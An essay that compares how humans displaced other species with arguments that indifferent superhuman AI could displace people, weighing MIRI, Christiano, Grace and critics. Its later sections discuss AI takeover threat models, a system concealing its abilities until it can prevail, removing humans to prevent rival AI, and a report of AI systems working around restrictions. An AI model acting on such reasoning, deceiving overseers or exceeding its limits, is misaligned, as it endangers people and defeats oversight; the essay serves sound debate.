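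The rats people keep and the rats they try to get rid of come from the same species, the brown rat. Brown rats breed fast, eat almost anything and tolerate people, which makes them cheap to keep in a laboratory and almost impossible to clear from a city. In the Canadian province of Alberta, inspectors have kept the province virtually free of wild brown rats since the 1950s, and residents may not keep them as pets, but universities can keep them for research.

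The rat's row in the table therefore has one set of conditions but three outcomes, because each outcome describes one relationship between rats and people, not the species as a whole.

### Which conditions sort the cases

Two conditions together separate the domesticated species from nearly all the others. People had some use for the live animal, and they could manage it in captivity, at least when it was young. The sea cow and the blue whale could not be managed in captivity, and the passenger pigeon did poorly on both conditions. This result is nearly true by definition, because people keep animals that are worth keeping and that they can keep. Meeting both conditions also protected only the captive population. Cattle were extremely valuable, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, still died out.

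Among animals that people did not keep, the effort needed to reach the last ones best separates the species that died out from those that survived. It was small for the passenger pigeon, the sea cow, the locust and the louse, all of which are extinct, and large for city rats and for wolves in remote country, which survived. The blue whale is the exception, since its last members also took little effort to reach, but the ban on hunting them came just in time.

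Range and breeding speed matter partly because they affect that cost, but neither is a reliable guide on its own. The locust bred extremely fast and the passenger pigeon lived across half a continent, yet both went extinct.

Competition for land helps explain why the aurochs disappeared before the wisent and why people hunted wolves so persistently, but it cannot explain what happened to the sea cow or the blue whale, which did not compete with people.

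People's attitudes toward a species are a poor guide to whether it survived. They hated the locust, valued the sea cow as food, guarded the last aurochs as royal game and gave no thought to the louse, and all four are extinct. They also hated rats, which are thriving. Concern saved animals such as the blue whale and the wolf when the people who felt it could stop what was killing them. The kings of Poland could forbid hunting the aurochs, but that was not enough to save it.

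The first dogs are the hardest case to fit. A hunter 20,000 years ago would have rated wolves on these conditions as dangerous rivals and could only have guessed at any use for them. Horses and zebras are also hard to fit because they would get much the same entries in most columns, yet people domesticated only horses.

### Whether domestication was a good outcome

Measured by total weight, domestic animals have been very successful. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, its people about 390 million, and its wild marine mammals about 40 million. Wild land mammals weigh about as much as the world's dogs, which Scientific American puts at 21 million tonnes. People, livestock and pets therefore make up about 94% of the total weight of mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's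 mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) rounds this to 95%, using the same data.

This dominance is recent. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domestic mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. The total weight of marine mammals fell by about 70%, although only about 2% of their species died out.

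Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of land mammals, including people, has roughly quadrupled since 1850 because fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops increased the food supply, so livestock did not simply replace wild animals. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* stresses that estimates for the time before people spread across the world are much less certain. Estimates for birds are also much less certain. Poultry seem to outweigh wild birds, but wild birds could make up anywhere from 14 to 44% of the combined weight.

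A population can grow enormously while its members live badly. Farmers kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them at about six weeks old. Breeders have selected meat chickens for such fast growth that, as Lord and colleagues note, the birds reproduce poorly unless farms control their feed closely. Farms therefore ration the parent birds, which spend much of their lives hungry. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying strains on the day they hatch, because the males lay no eggs and put on little meat. Lord and colleagues also report that some dog breeders favoured skeletons so deformed that the dogs rarely produce healthy pups without a vet's help.

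The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen thought that farm animals still benefited from being farmed. He argued that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would be hardly any pigs. Henry Salt, a campaigner for animal rights, replied in 1914 that this compares life with nonexistence, and that an animal that never exists has lost nothing. Salt's reply is a persuasive objection to excusing bad treatment on the grounds that the animal would otherwise not exist. It does not settle whether a good life on a farm benefits the animal, and some philosophers think it does.

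Comparing farmed animals with wild ones is also difficult. If a population is stable, each junglefowl hen leaves on average only two young that live to breed. The rest die, often within weeks, of hunger, cold or predators. A cow with good pasture and a vet may well have an easier life than an aurochs did, but a hungry breeding hen can hardly have an easier life than a junglefowl. Since chickens far outnumber all other farmed birds and mammals, the typical domestic animal's life today is closer to the hen's than to the cow's.

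Domestication gave people more food and transport but did some harm to their health. It may have saved the dromedary, but it helped to destroy the aurochs. Lord and colleagues raise the possibility that no wild populations will remain and that every surviving species will have adapted to human surroundings. A count of living species would not show this loss of wild populations.

### Limits of the comparison

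All these cases involve humans, and no other species has had comparable power over the rest. Nobody can therefore tell which patterns would hold for any powerful species and which are peculiar to humans. Human cultures vary, but all people can live on meat and grain, and most seem to be drawn to young animals, which may be how wolf pups first got into camps.

Hindsight affects the entries, because anyone who rates a wolf pup's usefulness today already knows about sheepdogs. It also affects the choice of conditions, as writers since Galton have picked traits to explain outcomes they already knew. Eight conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and eleven species can fill at most eleven of them. With so many combinations empty, someone who keeps looking can find a rule that sorts the eleven correctly, whether or not it works for a twelfth.

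The cases are also less independent than they look. The people who domesticated dromedaries already kept other livestock and knew how to manage a herd. Railways carried both passenger pigeons and bison hides to market. Galton himself raised this objection, which anthropologists still call Galton's problem, in 1889, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor had compared the customs of some 350 societies. He pointed out that neighbouring societies copy one another, so many apparent cases might be one.

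A stronger test would rate species before anyone knows what will happen to them. Lord and colleagues propose something close to this. They hypothesize that the spread of a species' populations along their scale of tolerance for human disturbance may predict whether the species is in danger, will become invasive in new places or can live in captivity. Biologists could test this over the coming decades on animals whose fate is still unknown, such as the scaly-foot snail.

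## The argument that indifferent AI would displace people

Some researchers expect companies to build AI systems more capable than any human. They forecast that people would then lose what they need to live, much as other species have lost it to people, even though the systems would not be hostile to humans.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known short version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now depend on humans to leave them enough forest. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes a passage in which Russell attributes human control over other species to intelligence. His "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

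The gorillas' history fits the comparison. Rwanda's government turned parkland over to pyrethrum growers because it wanted farmland, not because it was hostile to gorillas. A speaker in Big Think's *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals* says that humans never conspired against gorillas but didn't care about them enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the gorilla comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also set out much of the theory behind it. One part, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not value what people value. Another part, instrumental convergence, holds that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make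 paperclips and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclip factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They predict AI systems that "will not hate us" but will pursue strange preferences of their own, as quoted in another summary, Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

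Yudkowsky had made the point about hatred long before, in an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016). He wrote that a paperclip-making AI would not need to hate people to hurt them. It could turn their atoms into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer. Caplan agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that does so as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Separating the AI's aims from their side effects gives four:

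1. Some AI systems will be able to prevail over human resistance.
2. Their aims will give human survival no weight.
3. Pursuing those aims on a large scale will use up or alter what people need to live.
4. Nothing will stop them in time.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole argument about 41% likely to hold. MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. If these premises describe the only route to extinction, that figure requires an average confidence of more than 97% in each.

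### Whether AI could prevail

The pump operators at Lake Pețea met no resistance from the snails. People would notice they were losing their water and fight back, so the argument about AI also needs the premise that AI could overpower them.

MIRI supports this premise with a comparison to Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its individual moves. It captures pieces because that helps it win, and it has no feelings about them. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two centuries of thinking each week.

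More intelligent species have not always controlled less intelligent ones. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human control is limited too, since brown rats still live in most large cities.

Rats survive because they breed fast and the last ones take so much effort to find. People breed slowly. Even the fastest-growing human populations have increased by only about 4% a year, so by the calculation for feral goats, losing a further 4% each year would shrink them. But people live on every continent and would hide better than goats, so hunting down the last of them could take a great deal of effort.

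An AI system would not have to exterminate people to prevail over them. People prevailed over gorillas without exterminating them, and now decide how much forest the gorillas get.

Several critics reject the premise because they think it misdescribes AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), call it a scandal that 1990s science fiction about machines casually eliminating people still shapes the debate. David Leslie, reviewing Russell's book for *Nature*, found its account of intelligence inconsistent and doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, according to an extract on Book Marks.

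The argument doesn't depend on the idea of a species, though. It needs only systems that keep working towards an outcome and change their plans when something gets in the way, as the chess engine Stockfish does. MIRI argues that companies are trying to build such systems because long, complicated tasks require this persistence. Such a system would also treat a person who tried to stop it as an obstacle.

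The critics have a stronger case about what AI can do now. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and others from both sides of the debate agreed that AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology until strong artificial general intelligence emerges. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when that will happen.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it could automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This bears on the first premise because gaining power over people is about as open-ended as a task can be. It is weaker evidence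 about future AI, which could improve abruptly. MIRI notes that AI went from losing to the worst professionals at the board game Go to beating the best within about a year.

### The weaker party as designer

The comparison with animals gives the least support to the second premise, that AI systems will be indifferent to people. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. If gorillas had spent a million years deciding which early humans could breed, and had favoured those that left gorillas alone, humans might now treat gorillas much better.

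Domestication is the nearest real case, because breeders have changed how animals behave towards people. Belyaev's team produced foxes eager for human contact within six generations. In every case, though, the breeders stayed more powerful than the animals. They also got traits they hadn't chosen, such as poor reproduction in meat chickens.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse surprises with AI. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AI systems rather than crafting them. According to MIRI, engineers design a learning procedure, which produces a network that performs well for reasons the engineers mostly can't explain.

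MIRI illustrates the danger with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which gave humans a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food. Similarly, training might give an AI system aims that match its developers' intentions only during training.

A serious weakness of the analogy is that evolution has no intentions. It cannot examine a half-finished animal and start again, whereas developers can test a system, find a fault and retrain it. MIRI replies that the tests leave out the situation that matters, when a system has a real chance of taking power. Until then, the system might behave well for reasons that would no longer apply. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper, which doesn't make the tiger want the keeper to live.

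In the terms of domestication research, MIRI claims that current training tames AI systems without domesticating them. That may be true, but the analogy cannot establish it, because training changes the system itself and copies of the system inherit the change, whereas a tiger's cubs do not inherit its training.

Developers also train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people need and why they matter. No animal had such an influence on the humans who displaced it. It would be surprising if the systems acquired no concern for people from this training.

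Knowledge of a species doesn't guarantee concern for it. Wolf hunters knew a great deal about wolves. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they suspect picking up values from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and life in tribes. They argue that even if an AI system did pick up some concern for people, its other preferences would distort that concern. They compare this to conservation, where people who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat animals alive. The condor's keepers saved the bird and probably destroyed its louse. By the same reasoning, an AI system that wanted to preserve humanity might first alter people to suit itself.

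This reply gives up part of the second premise. An AI system that keeps an edited version of humanity is not indifferent to people, because it has an aim that concerns them. Yudkowsky and Soares need the broader claim that AI systems are unlikely to care about people in the right way. That claim is easier to defend, since there are many wrong ways to care, but it leads less directly to the conclusion that people would share the thermal snail's fate.

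Evidence from current AI systems is hard to interpret. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended model actions describes systems that worked around restrictions while pursuing a task, but it is unclear whether this resembles indifference to the people who set the restrictions or poor judgement about what was allowed.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and considers what the ants could sensibly have asked for. He sets aside how they could have done it, and acknowledges that people create AI, whereas ants did not create humans.

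He answers with a series of imaginary memoirs. In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they are helpless when the colonies start to die. In the second, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them across much of the land and release them beside ant colonies to be killed. The goat hunters in Australia who released animals to shoot later had a similar incentive. In the last memoir, a council of humans argues over what the ants would want if they could understand physics.

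Conitzer finds none of these arrangements fully satisfactory, because the ants' concepts don't cover most of what humans can do. None of his humans is indifferent to ants, so he describes how things could go wrong even if the second premise is false.

Conitzer's conclusion depends on how wide the gap between people and AI is. Unlike ants, people can ask for explanations and could insist on approving major decisions. Conitzer doubts that people, given enough help, could eventually understand anything an AI system understood, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He suspects that many AI safety researchers have a smaller gap in mind, and thinks their methods may be useful in that case.

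### Land, heat and sunlight

MIRI gives three reasons why an AI system with unrelated aims might destroy humanity. It could take the resources people live on. Its industry could make the planet uninhabitable. Or it could remove people because they might build a rival AI system.

The last reason doesn't involve indifference, because an AI system that killed people to prevent competition would be targeting them, as ranchers targeted wolves. Only the other two reasons resemble the incidental extinctions, and MIRI itself illustrates them with the crabgrass on a construction site.

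A rough calculation suggests that industry alone could displace people by heating the planet. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nine doublings would raise energy use to about 10,000 terawatts. If that energy came from nuclear fusion, or any source other than sunlight, the waste heat would warm the planet by at least 5°C. Three more doublings would add more than 25°C to that, and hardly anyone could survive outdoors.

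At 2% growth a year, energy use takes 35 years to double, so those twelve doublings would take about four centuries. MIRI expects machinery that can copy itself to grow far faster. If it doubled every month, the same growth would take a year. The danger therefore depends on a growth rate that no industry has approached, although bacteria and algae routinely exceed it.

The animal record strongly supports the idea that a powerful species can destroy others by using resources those species need, but it gives less support to the idea that people would be among the victims. Most species that died out as a side effect had small ranges, and many, like thermal snails, could live in only one kind of place. People, like rats, live almost everywhere and can eat almost anything.

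That flexibility would protect a few people much better than it would protect eight billion. The world's grain stocks would last roughly four months, so a project that took over most farmland could kill billions of people. Some people would survive elsewhere by fishing, herding or gathering. Extinction would require damage that reached everywhere, as extreme heat would. The closest parallel is the emperor penguin, which lives far from people but is losing its breeding ice to warming, though nobody meant to harm it.

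One objection is that an AI system could find far more material and energy beyond Earth, which intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI able to build machinery throughout the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone.

People who defend the argument reply that an AI system would start on Earth, would probably use what was nearest first, and could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI left the planet itself alone. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky compared the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of a $170 billion fortune, and pointed out that billionaires do not give $77 to everyone who asks.

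The reply works only if an AI system places no value at all on human survival. Such a system would not accept even a small loss to spare people. But a system that valued human survival even slightly might accept a loss to spare the Earth. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the second.

### The claim that most species get along

Other, more hopeful critics argue that relations between species mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, and that extermination is rare. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than killing them, and ignore plankton. On this view, greater capability would not change how likely an AI system is to eliminate people, because it would make both avoiding and eliminating them easier.

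Recorded extinctions seem to support this, since they amount to about one in 2,000 named species. But a survey of today's relations between species leaves out extinct species, such as the moa.

The result also depends on which species one counts. Most plankton live where people do not, whereas AI systems would draw on land, power and water that people already use. Large land animals are a closer comparison, and most of the very largest died out as modern humans spread. All other human species are also extinct, although nobody knows how much modern humans contributed. Bees are a mixed example, because people keep honey bees but have done little for most other bee species.

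The claim about capability has some support. Vegetable oils replaced whale oil, so better technology did eventually make it cheaper to leave whales alone. But better ships and harpoons came first, and whalers had used them to kill most of the large whales by the time vegetable oils replaced whale oil.

The critics are right that a difference in power does not automatically lead to extermination. But the share of species that humans have exterminated doesn't show how likely AI would be to exterminate people unless people resemble the average species. The average species is probably an unnamed insect that doesn't need the electricity humans use, whereas people and AI would both need electricity.

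### Whether anyone would stop it in time

Kapoor and colleagues think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In their example from medicine, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. If institutions slowed all of AI's effects in this way, people would have time to notice harm and respond. Kapoor and colleagues also want societies to become better at withstanding harm from AI, which they call the most neglected defence.

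MIRI accepts that such bottlenecks exist. A car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times quicker, because of traffic and time spent in the shop. But MIRI expects a very fast thinker to get by with few tests, as the designers of space probes do, and to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes that can be built quickly.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the coming changes will require much faster decisions than human institutions were built to make. Slow institutions may delay the use of AI, but they also delay any defence against it. Which delay matters more depends on whether AI systems would need anyone's permission to do harm.

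The decline of South Asia's vultures shows how little protection slow institutions can give. Diclofenac spread through ordinary purchases, and no institution was watching for its effect on birds until most of the vultures were dead.

People have usually been slow to protect other species, but people threatened by AI would be acting to save their own lives. Probably the most important difference between people and the animals they displaced is that people can read about their own decline, argue about its cause and pass laws to stop it.

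MIRI gives two reasons why it might not be enough. A superintelligent system would hide its abilities and intentions until it could win, so people might see no decline to respond to. And as economies come to depend on AI, shutting it down will become more expensive. Protection for right whales has stalled in a similar way because it would now cost lobster fishers money.

The first of these reasons makes the argument hard to test. If a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to prevail, its behaviour before then would look the same as a harmless system's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, since they published the piece through Mechanize, and they report that critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

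Researchers can test some parts of the argument before anyone builds a superintelligence. They can measure whether AI systems can carry out long, open-ended projects, how quickly that ability grows, and whether the systems stop when told to. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended research test regularly on newer models.

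## Whether usefulness, bargaining or concern would protect people

An AI system able to take the land and energy people need might still have a reason to leave them enough. Farmers fed horses because they needed their work, and governments protected gorillas partly for money and partly out of concern. People might also be able to protect themselves by bargaining, which gorillas could not do because they cannot talk.

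### Gains from trade

People who expect to stay useful to AI often appeal to comparative advantage, an idea usually credited to the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, who doubts that this would save anyone, explains it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

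| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. It therefore makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and works fewer hours than if it had made them all itself. If AI systems were Freedonia and people were Sylvania, there would always be some task worth leaving to people.

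Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but objects that it takes Sylvania's existence for granted. Freedonia might gain more by seizing Sylvania's land and using it to make hot dogs than by trading. European settlers in North America bought huge quantities of furs and deerskins from Native Americans and took most of their land anyway. Trade would protect people from an AI system only if they could turn the Earth's sunlight into more of what it wanted than its own machines could. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage identifies who should do which task but doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to eat.

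### Horses after the tractor

Working horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer has three acres to plough each day and hires out any spare capacity for hauling. The horse should plough, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles, while the horse could haul only 5 itself.

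Suppose hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, so the horse earns the farmer a dollar a day. If feeding and looking after it costs $1.50, the farmer is better off without it, even though it is still doing the job it is relatively best at. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage quoted by the blogger Philip Greenspun, wrote that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

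Earlier inventions had not put horses out of work. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and cheaper transport meant more goods to move. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but they also brought freight to stations, and horses hauled it the rest of the way. In England the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. By 1900, predictions that machines would replace horses had been failing for a century.

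The internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The country's horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

The land that had fed the horses went to other uses, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict. A grown farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. American farmers and hauliers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers planted the freed cropland with food and fibre for people. They also switched most of the horses' pasture, some 80 million acres, to dairy cows and beef cattle.

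Cheaper feed didn't save the horses. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, just as horses' work was losing value, but a horse also needed a stable, a vet and a good deal of the farmer's time. By 1944 tractors were saving American farmers some 760 million hours of animal care a year, according to Olmstead and Rhode.

Few of the animals were killed at first. In 1940 some 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, and federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only 19,000 of them. Many farmers kept their old animals out of attachment after buying a tractor, and the population shrank largely because farmers didn't replace the animals that died. The population later recovered somewhat, to 5.3 million horses and their relatives in 1999. Most of the remaining work, such as racing and pony rides, requires an actual horse. A comment under *Why comparative advantage does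 not help horses* suggests that people enjoy riding because horses were once useful, in which case some affection outlasted the usefulness. Many Amish farmers still plough with horses because their churches restrict tractors.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, expects people to do better than horses did. He argues that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AI's lead over people will vary from task to task, which leaves people room to specialise. He adds that people can use new machines, which horses couldn't, and that people own the AI systems and will spend much of the extra income on things that other people make or do.

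Tabarrok's first point is historically doubtful. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could do both came out in 1924. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Tractors' limits kept horses in use for a few decades, until manufacturers built machines that could do the remaining work. His second point is a real difference, and it should hold for as long as a person with a machine produces more than the machine alone. His third assumes that people are still in charge. That is reasonable in a debate about wages, which was his subject, but it is in dispute if an AI system could take resources without people's consent.

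### Ants as trading partners

A common reply to the idea of bargaining with a far more capable AI is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing people want and couldn't simply take. She thinks ants could offer mostly work, which nobody can take from them by force. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for leaks behind walls, dig tunnels for cables or drive off other insects. They could also agree to stay out of kitchens.

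Grace estimated what such work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raised this to $5 because foraging ants normally collect more than they eat. She based her estimate of their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a shredded bread roll, which is about 50 grams. Ants could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States. The figures are guesses, but the ants would have to cost seven times as much to match one hour of human work.

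In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell them what job needs doing or that a reward will follow. Ants may also lack the concepts needed for trade, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Yet even a very simple message could make some trade possible. If people could tell the ants in a house that leaving at once would save their lives and earn them a plate of honey, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't prevent trade between AI systems and people. She doubts that people would need to understand an AI system's most advanced ideas to make a deal with it.

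Grace concedes that the comparison is less favourable to people in another way, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything people can. She also grants that a creature nobody can talk to is in practice useless, so the treatment of ants might still show what happens to the weak and useless. She replies that an unskilled creature that understands speech can at least get out of the way, which is useful to whoever would otherwise have to remove it. And AI systems might become very powerful some time before they become better than people at every task, which would leave people some niche uses for a while.

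Honey bees are a hard case for this argument because people profit from them without being able to talk to them. The beekeeper calms the hive with smoke, takes the honey, often leaves cheaper syrup in its place, and replaces queens that perform badly. Commercial keepers truck hives from orchard to orchard. The bees get a dry box and treatment for parasites. Some people would call this trade and others exploitation, but the beekeeper sets the terms either way. If bees could talk, they could ask for better terms, but they would still need a way to make the beekeeper agree.

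### Who would enforce the bargain

The greater honeyguide, an African bird, comes closer to trading with people than the honey bee does. It eats beeswax and leads people to wild bees' nests, which they break open. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported in 2016 that Yao honey hunters in Mozambique use a special call that roughly triples their chance of finding a nest with a bird's help. The Yao leave wax for the bird. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, though, Brian Wood and colleagues found in 2014 that hunters often bury or burn the leftover comb to keep the bird hungry so that it goes on guiding, and the bird can do little about it. The partnership has faded in places where people now buy their sugar.

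Being able to speak and even sign treaties has not always protected weaker peoples either. The United States signed a treaty with the tribes of the Flathead Reservation in 1855 but later took some of their land for the bison refuge.

A bargain lasts when the stronger side still needs what the weaker one provides, or when someone else will punish a breach. People might threaten to build a rival AI system, but MIRI lists that threat as one reason an AI system would have to remove people. Commenters on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggest that an AI system might treat people well to show other powerful parties, perhaps aliens, that it can be trusted. That would work much like a firm's reputation, but it depends on other parties that may not exist.

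Usefulness protects a partner only until something better can replace it. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people still keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the same material into something more useful. On his account, a capable enough AI system would know how to do this with the material in people, and would stop trading with them.

### How little concern would be enough

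Even if people had nothing to offer, an AI system that cared about them slightly might spare them. Both sides of this dispute think sparing people would take few resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growing their food takes far more.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, took up the point in a comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The main loss from keeping the Earth habitable would be a delay in the system's industrial expansion, probably of about a month. Even a faint preference about people would outweigh such small stakes. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is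 about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in, and many other things they care about only a little.

Christiano thinks such a faint preference is quite likely. In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued that humans, the only example so far of a highly intelligent mind, devote well over a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to repay them. Training might give AI systems something similar, since they learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating people kindly. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because rival AI systems might fight one another or because a fairly weak one might kill people to win.

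Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire who could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but won't give $77 away, is meant to show that wealth doesn't lead to spending without a wish to spend. This is a reply to people who expect the Earth to be safe merely because the solar system is large. It doesn't rebut Christiano's claim that the wish would probably exist, and a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* complained that Yudkowsky had not addressed this stronger argument.

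Soares replies that getting an AI system to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values. He accepts that an AI system might well end up caring about something rather like humans, but he worries about what it would then do. He compares this to his own attitude to fish. If he could satisfy the wishes of all the world's fish for $5, he might pay, but he would rather spend the $5 on turning them into wiser creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might regard as the end of fish.

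Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help the fish would notice that the fish hated the plan, and would try something else. He thinks only an unusual kind of moral theorist would go ahead anyway. This seems right about ordinary kindness, but kindness to animals often takes the form Soares fears. Pet owners, for example, have their animals neutered without asking what the animals would prefer.

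Another commenter in that exchange hated factory farming and would have spent a large part of their money to end it, but would not have minded a future without chickens. People who care about a species' suffering do not always want the species to continue. Others pointed out that an AI system with a trace of kindness might equally have a trace of spite, or might enjoy having power over people. Christiano accepted that this was possible. He was arguing that complete indifference is unlikely.

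Human spending on wildlife partly supports his view. The share the world spends on biodiversity is more than a billion times the trillionth he had in mind, yet species keep dying out, partly because little of the money reaches most threatened species. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a small concern can also go unmet because nobody gets round to it, as people and organisations rarely do tiny, cheap things unrelated to their main work. It adds that slight concern would not be enough if the AI system were impatient, or if several were racing one another and none could risk slowing down.

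Redwood Research nevertheless estimates a roughly 70% chance that an AI system would have a small motive to keep people alive and that this motive would be enough. Allowing for deaths in the takeover itself, it estimates that about half of all people would die and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. A reader who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance that the AI system would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Nobody has data that could settle which estimate is closer, so the numbers mainly show how much informed people disagree.

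### Gentleness that goes one way

People could also feel concern for AI systems. Carlsmith regrets that people discuss advanced AI almost entirely as a tool or a competitor. He would like more of the care that the film-maker Craig Foster showed a wild octopus, which he visited every day until it trusted him enough to sit on his chest. Carlsmith suggests thinking of some future AI systems as fellow creatures, whether or not they turn out to be conscious.

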